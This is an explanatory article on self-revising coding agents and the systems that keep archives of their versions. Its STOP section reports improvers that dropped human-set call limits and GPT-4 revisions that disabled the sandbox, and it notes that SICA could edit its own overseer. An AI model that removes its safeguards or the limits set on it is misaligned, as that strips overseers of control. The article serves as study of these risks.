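# Self-improving agents that keep an archive: one agent or a population of successors

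## Self-revising agents and the difference between a line and a tree

A self-revising agent is an AI system that edits its own program and then runs the edited version. Most current examples are coding agents, which use a language model to search through files, change them and run tests in order to fix or extend software. A coding agent is itself largely code, so it can edit its own source files as it would those of any other project.

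The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that design better machines, and in 1987 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a learning framework in which a system generates and evaluates modified descendants of itself. As Ren, Chen and colleagues recount in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, may rewrite any part of itself, but only once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Practical systems test each change instead of requiring a proof, and then keep or discard it.

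*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for saying that an agent has revised itself. The change must alter a reusable part of the agent, it must come from the agent's own coding experience, later work must use it, and a comparison with the earlier agent must show that the later work improved. An agent that repairs a bug in somebody else's program has not revised itself. Nor does AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding new algorithms, meet the conditions when it only searches for better task programs.

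### Foundation model and scaffold

These agents have two parts, a foundation model and a scaffold. The foundation model is a large pretrained model, such as one of the Claude or GPT models, that takes in text and produces text, including commands for other programs to carry out. It keeps no memory from one call to the next. The scaffold, which many engineers call a "harness", surrounds the model. Ren and colleagues write an agent at time t as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the foundation model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold, which consists of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Control logic is ordinary code that determines, for example, when to retry a failed task.

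An agent could in principle change either part. But changing the weights requires an expensive training run, and most systems that keep many versions of an agent freeze the foundation model and change only Σ.

One edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a system that keeps its working versions and may edit any of them again, is an example of such a change. The system's first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. Its edit command replaced the entire contents of a file with new text. To change one line in a thousand-line file, the foundation model therefore had to produce all thousand lines again, and a slip in any of them could damage code unrelated to the task.

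A later version has a command named `str_replace` instead. It takes an old string and a new one, and replaces the old string only if it occurs exactly once in the file. Otherwise, the file stays unchanged and the foundation model receives an error message.

The agent made this edit in its own source files. It deleted the old command, wrote the new function, updated the tool description that the foundation model reads before using the tool, and added tests for missing and repeated strings. The model's weights did not change. From then on, the agent could safely make small changes in every project it worked on, including its own scaffold. Getting better at coding may therefore also make an agent better at revising itself. Zhang and colleagues build their system on this idea and state that it is an assumption.

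### Replacing a version or keeping it

Suppose version 1 of an agent edits its own scaffold and produces version 2. In linear self-revision, version 2 replaces version 1, and any further edit starts from version 2. Zhou and colleagues give the general rule that a candidate becomes the current agent if it passes, and the current agent stays if it fails, so there is one current version at any time.

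In branching self-revision, the archive keeps version 1 alongside version 2, and both can still be edited. Version 1 can then produce a version 3 that has none of version 2's changes, and version 2 can produce a version 4.

```
Line:    1 → 2 → 3

Tree:    1 ─┬─ 2 ── 4
            └─ 3
```

The archive is the stored set of versions from which the next one to edit is chosen. The version being edited is the parent, and the resulting version is the child. In the tree above, version 1 is the parent of 2 and 3. A lineage is the chain from the first agent to a given version, so the lineage of version 4 is 1, 2, 4. A clade, a term from biology, is a version together with all its descendants. The clade of version 2 consists of 2 and 4, and the clade of version 1 is the whole tree.

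Zhang and colleagues give the procedures for their branching system and for a linear variant without an archive, and the two differ in only one assignment. Where *c* is a new child and *s* is its test score, the branching system runs A ← A ∪ {(c, s)}, which adds the child to the archive A. The linear variant runs A ← {(c, s)}, which leaves the child as the only member.

An agent's history is a tree only if an older version can become a parent again. A team may save every past version in case something breaks, but if new edits always start from the current version, the history is still a line.

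The outer loop is the program that picks the parents, runs the tests and stores the children. People usually write it, and the agents usually cannot change it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents rewrite their own tools and prompts but have no access to the rules for choosing parents or admitting children to the archive. A child enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scores no higher than its parent.

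The tests are mostly coding benchmarks, and two of them recur. SWE-bench gives an agent a Python project and a real GitHub issue, and hidden tests check whether the agent's changes resolve the issue. Polyglot consists of programming tasks in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, most of which require writing a single-file solution from scratch. Neither benchmark tests honesty, caution or obedience to instructions, so an outer loop that uses only these scores picks parents without direct information about those traits.

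### Identity and two children

When an agent's revisions form a line, it is natural to describe them as changes to one agent, much as a person who learns a language is still the same person. This description creates a logical problem when the revisions form a tree.

The word "same" has two uses. Two copies of a novel are the same book in the sense that they are exactly alike, which philosophers call qualitative identity. The copy someone lent out in May and the copy that came back in June may be the same in the stricter sense that they are one object, which is called numerical identity. Numerical identity is symmetric and transitive. If a is identical to b, then b is identical to a, and if b is also identical to c, then a is identical to c.

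Suppose that versions 2 and 3, the children of version 1, are each numerically identical to version 1. Then they must also be identical to each other. But they have different code, they can run side by side, and someone could delete one and keep the other, so they are two things. At least one of them is therefore not identical to version 1, and if the two edits were equally large, nothing in the parent or the children favours one child over the other. Philosophers call this kind of case fission and disagree about how to resolve it. A line does not produce the contradiction, because each version has only one successor.

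In textbook cases of division, such as an amoeba splitting in two, only the two offspring are left, but in the tree, version 1 stays in the archive after producing a child, unchanged and ready to run. A single child is therefore enough to raise the question of identity, since both the parent and the edited child continue what was there before.

The puzzle has also come up outside philosophy, in the debate about recursive self-improvement, the prospect of AI systems that build ever better versions of themselves. In an opinion piece, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Salvaggio asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" is, and remarks that where we draw the boundary around a system affects what we think it can do. When a system keeps an archive, we can draw that boundary in several places, partly because "version" can mean more than one thing.

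### Stored code, running process and character

A version can be the stored code of a scaffold, with a note of which foundation model it calls. In this sense a version never changes, because an edit creates a new version and leaves the old one as it was, whether or not anyone keeps it.

A version can also be a running process. Each time the outer loop runs the stored code on a task, it starts a process that builds up a working state and then ends. Ren and colleagues distinguish this short-lived state, which includes intermediate plans and short-term working memory, from the lasting configuration of weights and scaffold, because the system usually discards it after the task. One stored version can run many times, sometimes in parallel. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, a version that passes a first check on ten tasks goes on to fifty more.

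The third sense is character, meaning the pattern in an agent's behaviour over many runs, such as a habit of testing before submitting or of admitting that a repair has failed. Character depends on both the scaffold and the foundation model. When Zhang and colleagues put other foundation models into the best scaffold from their SWE-bench run, the agent solved 33.0% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini and 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures measure skill, but they show how much the behaviour of the same scaffold can change with a different model.

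A shared purpose doesn't guarantee similar code or behaviour either. Two versions from that run, numbers 6 and 24, both came from attempts to give the agent finer control over file edits. Version 6 kept the old edit command and added options for lines and tokens, while version 24 replaced the command with `str_replace`. Version 6 scored 23.3% and version 24 scored 40.5%. The gap is only a rough guide to how much better one design is, because the outer loop tests strong versions on more tasks than weak ones and the two versions may also differ in other edits.

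Work on the identity of chatbots draws similar distinctions. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) ask which entity would be the mind if a language model had one. They compare several candidates, including the model as an abstract function, the hardware that runs it, the "virtual instance" (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines) and the persona. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, one argument against the abstract model is that a model does not change during a conversation, which is also true of stored code.

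These proposals are about conversations and need adjustment to apply to an archive. If all versions call the same frozen foundation model, the whole tree is one thing under a criterion based on weights, but even two tests of version 1 are separate things under a criterion based on single runs. Language models can also learn to apply such criteria to themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five answers to what "I" refers to (weights, instance, family, goal and preference), each with its own conditions for remaining the same and for ceasing to exist.

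Character works differently from the other two senses. Loi's *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes a character from its bearer, the thing that has it. Several bearers can have the same character, and a bearer can persist while its character changes. Loi compares character to a guitarist's style, which another player can reproduce without becoming that guitarist. The argument is conceptual and concerns Claude's conversational manner, but the distinction applies well to the tree. Versions 2 and 3 can both have version 1's character without contradiction, because sharing a character is qualitative identity, which comes in degrees.

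### Asking whether values stayed the same

A question about an agent's values is, for practical purposes, a question about its character, so one can investigate it without first deciding which version is "really" the original agent. Value stability here means how much a specified disposition, measured the same way each time, stays the same across versions. One such disposition is how often an agent reports a failed test when nothing forces it to.

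When an agent's versions form a line, comparing the first version with the current one gives a single answer for how much each disposition has changed. If the agent showed a disposition 80% of the time at first and shows it 60% of the time now, the rate has fallen by 20 points. The rate may have changed steadily or unevenly in between, but there is only one path and one current version.

Suppose the rates in the four-version tree are 80% for version 1, 70% for version 2, 100% for version 3 and 60% for version 4 (these numbers are invented). The rate fell by 20 points along the lineage 1, 2, 4 and rose by 20 points along the lineage 1, 3. Drift along a lineage is this kind of change, from the first agent to a later version on the same chain. The spread between branches is the difference between the versions at the ends of different chains, which is 40 points for versions 3 and 4. The average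 of versions 3 and 4 is 80%, the same as the rate for version 1, so someone who looked only at the average would miss both changes.

All of these are correct answers to "did its values stay the same?", because "its" can refer to version 3, version 4 or the archive as a whole. Someone who uses version 4 needs to know the drift along its lineage. Anyone who lets the outer loop continue also needs to know the spread, because versions 3 and 4 can both become parents.

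## Gödel Agent, the Self-Taught Optimizer and SICA: one current version at a time

Linear self-revision is older than language models. In Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, each rewrite replaces the previous code. Three systems built on language models follow the same pattern: the Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP (October 2023), Gödel Agent (October 2024) and SICA, short for Self-Improving Coding Agent (April 2025). Unlike the Gödel machine, none of them requires a proof that a change is good. They differ in how a new version replaces the old one and in what happens to the old one.

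### The Gödel machine's proof rule

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a computer that has a single life, running from time step 1 to time step T. Its program starts with two parts. One part deals with the environment and earns rewards, and it can be any existing learning algorithm. The other part searches for proofs. The utility function u gives the total reward that the machine can expect from the present moment to the end of its life:

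```
u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + ... + r(T) | s, Env ]
```

Here s is the complete state of the machine, including its program, and Env is the state of the environment.

The proof searcher works from axioms, statements that it may take as given. They describe how the hardware moves from one state to the next, which events bring reward, what the machine may assume about its environment, the utility function, and the machine's own initial program. From these the searcher generates pairs, each made up of a candidate program named *switchprog*, which would carry out a rewrite, and a proof about that candidate. The machine runs *switchprog* only if the proof ends in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

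```
u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁) ]  >  u[ s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁) ]
```

The *switchbit* is a bit of memory that determines which program runs after time t₁. If it is 1 at t₁, control passes to *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the old program keeps running. The theorem therefore states that rewriting at t₁ has a higher expected utility than not rewriting then.

If the machine keeps the old program, that program continues its search and might find a better rewrite later, so the right-hand side of the inequality already includes the value of every rewrite the search could still produce. Schmidhuber derives a "global optimality theorem" from this: if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for another one. The machine only needs to prove which utility is larger, without calculating either. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a rewrite doubles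 the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. Installing it takes a negligible part of the machine's lifetime, so proving that it is worthwhile may be easy.

The rule also covers the utility function, which the machine may replace only after proving that the new one is better by the current one's standard. Arguments that a self-modifying agent will keep its goals start from a similar idea.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over some rewrites that would help, because by Gödel's incompleteness theorem any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. It also misses every improvement whose proof it cannot find in the time it has. The initial proof searcher is optimal only up to a constant factor, which can be enormous. It tries short proof-writing programs first, and for a program of l instructions drawn from a set of K, the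 factor is K to the power l. With ten possible instructions and a program twenty instructions long, the factor is 10²⁰.

Coding agents face a further obstacle that faster proof search would not remove. For example, one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine added a `str_replace` command to its own tools. A proof that this edit raises expected reward would need premises about how the foundation model will use the command and which projects and issues the agent will meet. The model's weights determine how it responds, but a proof would have to reason through billions of numbers for a vast range of inputs. One can only make assumptions about future issues, and the proof would be no more reliable than those assumptions. Ren and colleagues mention a 2012 attempt to implement a Gödel machine, but current systems built on language models test their changes rather than prove that they help.

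Testing was not a real option in Schmidhuber's setting, because the machine has only one lifetime and testing a policy over a whole lifetime would use it up. With coding agents, researchers can reset a benchmark and run the same agent on it as often as their budget allows. They can therefore replace proofs with scores, and they have a reason to keep old versions, since anyone can run them again under the same conditions.

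Schmidhuber had also used measurement in the 1990s, in the success-story algorithm. At certain points in a learner's life, this algorithm undoes self-modifications that have not been followed by a higher rate of reward. The learner's history still has no branches, but the algorithm can remove the most recent changes from it.

### Gödel Agent: patching a program while it runs

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adopted the aim that a program should be able to revise every part of itself, but replaced proofs with feedback from tasks. The agent is written in Python, where editing a source file does not normally affect a program that has already loaded it. Gödel Agent therefore uses monkey patching, which replaces functions and classes in the running program's memory, so that it can change without a restart.

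The agent consists of a policy π, which solves tasks, and a learning algorithm I, which revises the agent. In most self-optimising agents the learning algorithm stays fixed, and only the policy changes in response to its score r:

```
π(t+1) = I( π(t), r(t) )
```

In Gödel Agent the learning algorithm is also one of its own inputs and outputs, where g is the goal, stated in words:

```
π(t+1), I(t+1) = I(t)( π(t), I(t), r(t), g )
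```

In each round, the foundation model receives the agent's code, the latest score and the goal, and chooses a series of actions. The four basic actions are to read the agent's own code, run the current policy to get a score, write new code into memory, and call the improvement function again. The last action lets the agent revise its own main routine. A running Python function continues with its old instructions even if it is replaced in memory. Yin and colleagues therefore had the improvement function call itself at the end of a round, so that the new call uses the version then in memory.

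Gödel Agent can change its policy, learning algorithm and set of actions. It does not change the foundation model's weights, which Yin and colleagues leave to future work. It can also edit the code that decides when to test, edit and stop, so it has hardly any outer loop that it cannot change.

Gödel Agent also lacks the pass-or-fail gate in Zhou and colleagues' rule for linear revision. A change takes effect as soon as the agent writes it and is scored only afterwards, so the agent has to detect any drop in the score and then repair or undo the change. If an action causes an error, the agent abandons the rest of that series of actions and carries the error message into the next round. The prompt also includes an instruction to restore the original state if a bug persists. When Yin and colleagues removed this error handling, accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell from 64.2% to 49.4%.

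The Gödel Agent paper tested its agent on four benchmarks, with six self-improvement runs per benchmark and up to 30 rounds per run. GPT-4o revised the agent, and the older and weaker GPT-3.5 answered the questions. The agent began with chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step. The main comparison was with Meta Agent Search, a 2024 system in which a meta agent writes new agents for the tasks but stays fixed itself.

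| Benchmark | Chain of thought | Meta Agent Search | Gödel Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 64.2 | 79.4 | 80.9 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 28.0 | 53.4 | 64.2 |
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 65.4 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.2 | 34.6 | 34.9 |

The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give credit for partly correct answers, and the others are percentages of correct answers. Gödel Agent is clearly ahead of Meta Agent Search only in mathematics, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap on the other three benchmarks. But Gödel Agent was much cheaper, at about $15 for a full run of 30 revisions, compared with $300 for Meta Agent Search.

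When Yin and colleagues ran the agent without the restriction to GPT-3.5, its mathematics score rose to 90.6%. They attribute this mainly to the agent calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o, for help. An edit to the scaffold can therefore change which foundation model does the work without changing any weights. Someone who identifies an agent by its weights would have to count the agent after such an edit as a different one.

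To see how often self-revision goes wrong, Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on the mathematics benchmark. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of them, 4% stopped unexpectedly, and 14% ended with a policy worse than the initial one, with some trials in more than one group. The unexpected stops typically came after the agent had damaged its own improvement module and could no longer edit itself. A single line of versions is vulnerable to such damage because the only version that could repair it is the one that no longer works. Yin and colleagues credit the agent's usual recovery from bad edits to its ability to change direction or return to an earlier algorithm. They do not describe keeping runnable earlier versions for this purpose. The agent does keep a growing history of its earlier steps, which is the main source of its cost.

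One Gödel Agent case study uses the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. The agent began by prompting a language model to solve the puzzle. After six failed attempts to improve this solver, the agent discarded it and wrote an ordinary search algorithm, which solved every puzzle. If a version is a running process, there was only one agent, since the same program kept running while its parts changed. But its final way of solving the puzzle had nothing in common with the original. Of the systems here, Gödel Agent is the clearest example of a single agent that changes itself, yet running as one continuous process did very little to preserve its character.

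### The Self-Taught Optimizer: an improver that works on its own code

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had split the process into separate programs a year earlier. The basic unit of STOP is an improver, a program I that takes a utility function u, a solution s and a language model L, and returns a new solution s′:

```
s′ = I(u, s, L)
```

The new solution should score higher than the old one under u. Solutions are themselves source code. Zelikman and colleagues wrote a very simple first improver, the seed improver, by hand. It sends the language model the current solution and a description of the utility function, collects several proposed improvements, scores them and returns the best.

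An improver is source code as well, so it can be the solution that an improver works on. This requires a score for improvers, which Zelikman and colleagues call the meta-utility. Where D is a set of training tasks, each with its own utility function u and starting solution s, the meta-utility of an improver I is

```
û(I) = (1/|D|) · Σ u( I(u, s, L) )      summed over the tasks (u, s) in D
```

In words, the improver works on every task in D, and its score is the average score of the solutions it returns. The whole system then follows from one recurrence:

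```
I(t) = I(t−1)( û, I(t−1), L )
```

In the first round, the seed improver receives its own source code as the solution to improve and the meta-utility as the score. It prompts the model for better versions of that code, measures how well each version improves solutions to the training tasks, and returns the best one as improver 1. Improver 1 then receives its own code and returns improver 2. When the model revises the improver, its prompt contains the improver's code and the general form of the meta-utility but not the tasks, so the model has no direct way to write the answers into the improver.

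The loop that runs the recurrence does not check whether improver t is better than improver t−1. The outcome depends entirely on the old improver's selection, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a bad step can lead to further decline.

#### Which models improved

The main test was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. A hidden rule labels each ten-bit string by whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. A few of the labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels of new strings. With the March 2023 version of GPT-4, the seed improver scored about 61%. The average score on unseen puzzles over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though not every run improved at every step.

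With the weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the average fell. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. Zelikman and colleagues describe two ways these runs failed, both caused by the improver rewriting its own code. Some new improvers replaced strings at random, with a small probability for each line of code. This did little harm to a short task solution but wrecked the improver's own code, which is longer. In other runs, most proposed changes made things worse, so an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged scored best. When such an improver is then applied to itself, it returns the same code, and no further improvement is possible. Mixtral declined more gradually because most of its changes were small and harmless, such as better documentation.

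The results for GPT-4 depend on an assumption similar to the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine. The meta-utility measures how well an improver improves task solutions, and Zelikman and colleagues expect a program that is good at this to also be good at improving improvers. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming such a link in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, because a system can keep producing better agents without getting better at producing them.

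STOP offers some evidence on this point, though not a full test. Zelikman and colleagues took one of the better improvers, from the fourth round of a run, and tried it on five kinds of problem that had not been used to develop it. It beat the seed improver on all five. On 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, the score rose from 21.2% with the seed to 75.1%, but on a variant of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. The later improver was therefore better at improving other programs. Testing whether it was also better at improving improvers would require giving both the same improver to improve and comparing the results.

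#### Branching inside a step

The improvers that GPT-4 wrote were often far more elaborate than the seed. The most common strategy was beam search, which keeps a list of attempts and develops the best few. Other improvers used genetic algorithms, which make random changes to a group of solutions and combine parts of them, or simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to escape a dead end. One improver from the tenth round of a run kept its three best solutions and switched between refining them and trying something new.

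When such an improver works on its own code, the solutions on its list are possible successors of itself. For the length of that step, the system holds a small population of improvers, and some of them may descend from others on the list. Then the step ends, the improver returns the single best candidate, and the rest are gone:

```
step t:   I(t−1) ─┬─ a
                  ├─ b ─┬─ d
                  │     └─ e   →  returned as I(t)
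                  └─ c
```

In the diagram, candidates a, b, c and d are discarded, and the next step starts from e alone. Zelikman and colleagues list this as a limitation, since their framework "maintains a single improver at each step" and some approaches might do better with a population. They add that an improver could sample from a population internally, but that the framework probably still biases the search. STOP's history is therefore a single line if one counts only the versions passed on to the next step, and a series of short-lived trees if one counts every candidate. Calling STOP one agent means treating the discarded candidates as drafts, although each is a complete program that the system ran and scored.

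#### Constraints that disappeared

Zelikman and colleagues also looked at whether the improvers kept to limits that people had set, which bears directly on value stability. They first wrote limits on the number of model calls into the seed improver's prompt, but later versions often left them out, with "simplification" as the stated reason. When nothing enforced the limits, most programs respected them at first, but those that ignored them scored higher, so the improver selected those programs. Since the code that contained the limits was also open to revision, the limits disappeared over successive versions. The researchers then moved them into the description of the utility function, which the improver does not rewrite.

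In a separate test, Zelikman and colleagues measured how often the model switched off the sandbox, a restricted environment for running untrusted code. A single setting in the program turned the sandbox on. Out of 10,000 revisions of the seed improver by GPT-4, 0.42% contained code that ran outside the sandbox, compared with 0.12% for GPT-3.5. A warning not to change the setting did not lower either rate. The reason given in the code comments was mostly efficiency, and the researchers found no plan that mentioned anything malicious.

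All 10,000 revisions started from the same seed, so the test measures how often one edit removes the safeguard, not how the rate changes over many edits. If every edit carried the same 0.42% risk and nothing restored the setting, about a third of lines of descent would have lost the sandbox after 100 edits. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on whether versions without the sandbox score better.

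The scoring code for the parity puzzle also had a flaw. When one revised program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape, the code calculated an accuracy of more than 1,000%. If a system keeps only one current version, an error like this can determine all later versions, because they all descend from the program with the false score.

### SICA: an archive with one growing point

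Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, were the first of these groups to use a full coding agent, one that can work on any software project. They point out that Gödel Agent revises itself through special tools for small parts of its code, and that STOP handles only algorithmic puzzles. SICA edits its entire Python codebase with the tools it uses for any other project, and acts as its own meta agent.

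The loop repeats three steps, where A(i) is version i of the agent:

1. Run A(i) on the benchmarks and store its score.
2. Find the version with the highest score so far.
3. Let that version edit its own code, with all earlier versions and their scores available to read, and store the result as A(i+1).

Half of the score for each problem comes from the benchmark result, a quarter from how far the cost stays below $10, and a quarter from how far the time stays below 300 seconds. A run that reaches the time limit loses half its score.

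The first version already had several sub-agents and what Robeyns and colleagues call an overseer, a language model that runs alongside the agent and checks on it every 30 seconds. If the agent gets stuck or strays from its task, the overseer can send it a message or cancel it. The overseer was part of the codebase, so SICA could revise its own overseer along with the rest of the code.

#### What fifteen edits achieved

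The main run had 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work, and OpenAI's o3-mini served as a reasoning sub-agent. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, the agent's score rose from 17% to 53% at iteration 14, then fell to 51% at iteration 15. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems, its score rose only from 65% to 71%. The average time per problem fell from 130 to 115 seconds.

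Many of the edits improved tools. Like the first agent of the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA could initially only overwrite whole files, but it soon wrote tools for changing parts of them. At iteration 9 it added a tool that finds where a Python program defines a given name.

These figures need some caution because the best version was selected by its score on the same tasks that Robeyns and colleagues report, so a lucky version was more likely to be the peak. With only 50 tasks, luck alone can move a result near 50% by several points. The five-minute limit also lowered the early scores, and Robeyns and colleagues say much of the early gain came from faster file editing and lower cost, which ordinary SWE-bench results would not reflect as much. The rise from 17% to 53% is still too large to put down to chance.

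The agent hardly improved in a second experiment, which used AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a difficult subset of GPQA. On its own, with reasoning effort set to high, o3-mini scored 87% and 79% on these tests, while the complete first version of SICA averaged 76% over the two. In many runs the main agent simply passed the question on to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the reasoning aids SICA later added interrupted the model's own chain of thought. A scaffold can help a great deal with long tasks that involve many files and tools, but it helps less when the model can already do most of the task by itself.

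#### Why the stored versions do not grow into a tree

SICA stores every version and its score, so an older version can produce another child if the newest one performs badly. This probably happened at iteration 14, after version 13 dropped to 27% on SWE-bench Verified. Version 12 was cheaper, faster and more accurate than version 13 on three of the four benchmarks, so version 13 was almost certainly not the best so far, in which case version 14 came from an earlier version.

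By the definition of branching self-revision this looks like a tree, since one parent can have several children. But the rule for choosing parents keeps the tree from spreading. Suppose that six versions have the following scores (the numbers are invented):

| Version | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 30 | 25 | 28 | 40 | 35 |
| Parent | none | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

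```
1 ── 2 ─┬─ 3
        ├─ 4
        └─ 5 ── 6
```

Only the current best version can have children. Version 2 is the best until version 5 appears, so it is the parent of 3, 4 and 5. Versions 3 and 4 were not the best when they arrived, and they cannot become the best later because their scores do not change and the highest score in the archive can only rise. They therefore never have children. After version 5 overtakes version 2, version 2 has no more children either. Each new best version is a child of the previous one, so all the parents lie on a single lineage, and versions off that lineage never have children.

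No later version starts from a failed version's code, but the editing version can read about it, and Robeyns and colleagues describe a failed version as an example of what not to do. Even so, they report that the first ideas in a run strongly influenced the later ones, which were often variations on the same theme, and that a poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of what followed. They could see this only by comparing runs, because each run develops only one beginning. Zhang, Hu and colleagues later tested a greedy rule of this kind against the Darwin Gödel Machine's own way of picking parents.

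Changes in an agent's values are easier to trace when only one version at a time is developed further. To find the drift from the first version to the current one, one has to follow only the versions that set a new best score, and can ignore the dead ends unless somebody decides to run them. Robeyns and colleagues did not measure values, but they do suggest adding safety tests to the benchmarks, so that each version has to take them before it can edit the next. If the safety result is just one more part of the average, a version could make up for a worse result by being faster or cheaper. A minimum safety score for every parent would rule that out.

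### Which of the three keep an archive

People often describe these systems together with the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can obscure the differences between them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), for instance, puts STOP, Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine in one group of systems that rewrite their own code "or manage agent archives". This is correct, but a reader could easily conclude that all three manage archives, when only the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

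Gödel Agent and STOP do not keep one, since neither procedure includes a store of versions from which to draw a parent.

SICA keeps an archive as a record to learn from and as a backup in case an edit fails. The archive is not a pool of possible parents, because only one stored version is eligible at any time. Meta Agent Search also keeps an archive, but it does not revise itself. It stores the agents it designs for tasks, while the meta agent that designs them stays the same.

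A small code change would turn SICA into a system that really branches. SICA's loop picks the stored version with the highest score. If it instead picked at random from all the stored versions, giving each some chance, versions 3 and 4 in the example could have children too. The rest of the loop could stay as it is.

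## The Darwin Gödel Machine: every working version is kept

SICA stores all its versions but only ever edits the best one. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues released in May 2025, a month after SICA, gives every stored version some chance of becoming a parent. It starts from a single coding agent and repeats five steps:

1. The outer loop picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate foundation model, OpenAI's o1, looks at something the parent did badly and proposes an improvement.
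3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and the edited copy is the child.
4. The outer loop tests the child on coding tasks.
5. If the child can still edit code, the outer loop adds it to the archive. If not, the outer loop discards it.

### How the outer loop picks a parent

The choice depends on two numbers for each agent: its score, which is the share of test tasks it solved, and the number of its children that work, meaning that they can edit code. The outer loop combines them into a weight, then divides each weight by the sum of all weights to get a probability:

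```
weight      = sigmoid(10 × (score − 0.5)) × 1 / (1 + working children)
probability = weight / (sum of all weights)
```

The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here it gives 0.5 for an agent that solves half its tasks and much less for weaker agents. The second factor, which Zhang and colleagues call a novelty bonus, halves an agent's weight after its first working child and cuts it to a third after the second. Suppose the archive holds three agents (the numbers are invented):

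| Agent | Score | Working children | Sigmoid | Novelty bonus | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.50 | 0.134 | 0.44 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.15 |

B is the most likely parent, even though A is the best agent. SICA's rule would pick A every time. Without the novelty bonus, A would have a 61% chance of being picked and C only 6%. If B produces a second working child, its weight drops to 0.090, below A's.

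Only working children lower an agent's weight, so an agent whose edits keep breaking the code does not lose any. The rule excludes agents with a perfect score, but no agent in these runs came close to one. Every other agent has some chance of being picked, though it can become very small. The first agent, with a score of 0.2, would have a weight of about 0.004 after ten working children. In a run of 80 iterations, an agent with that weight may never be picked again.

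### From a failed task to a stored child

After choosing a parent, the outer loop chooses what the parent should try to improve. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) describes this step in a re-analysis of the system's public logs. In the Polyglot runs, the loop picks one of the parent's failed tasks at random. In the SWE-bench runs, it first goes through up to three goals that the designers wrote in advance, and each has a 25% chance of being chosen if the loop reaches it. The first is "solve empty patches", which is included only if at least 10% of the parent's tasks ended without any change to the code. The second is "solve stochasticity", which refers to the randomness in the model's answers. The third is "solve context length", which is included only if the parent ran out of room for text on a task it failed. If none of these is chosen, the edit starts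 from one of the parent's failed tasks. For a parent that qualifies for all three goals, the chance of this is 0.75³, or about 42%.

When an edit starts from a failed task, o1 receives the agent's code, the log of the attempt, the GitHub issue, the agent's attempted fix, and the hidden tests with their results. It summarises what went wrong, lists possible improvements, picks one, and writes it up in the form of a GitHub issue about the agent's own code. The parent agent receives only this issue and a suggestion for how to implement the change.

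Because o1 sees the hidden tests, it could pass the answers on to the agent. Zhang and colleagues prompt o1 for an improvement that is not specific to any one issue, and they report that they looked through the logs and edits and found no solutions written into the code. The best agent also did better on a benchmark not used in its development, which memorised answers could not explain.

Testing runs in stages to save money, and the first ten tasks mainly show whether a child can still edit code. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of its first sixty tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140. On Polyglot, only children that solve more than 40% of the first ten tasks go on to the next fifty. The SWE-bench tasks come from only three Python projects, with the first sixty drawn from Django and Sphinx and the other 140 from Django and Astropy.

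### What 80 iterations produced

Over 80 iterations, each producing one child, the best score in the archive rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. On the Polyglot tasks that guided the second run, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and best agents on the full Polyglot benchmark, where the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This smaller gain is to be expected, because the outer loop had chosen the best agent by its score on the smaller set of tasks. They did not run a similar check on all of SWE-bench, so the 50.0% may also be somewhat inflated.

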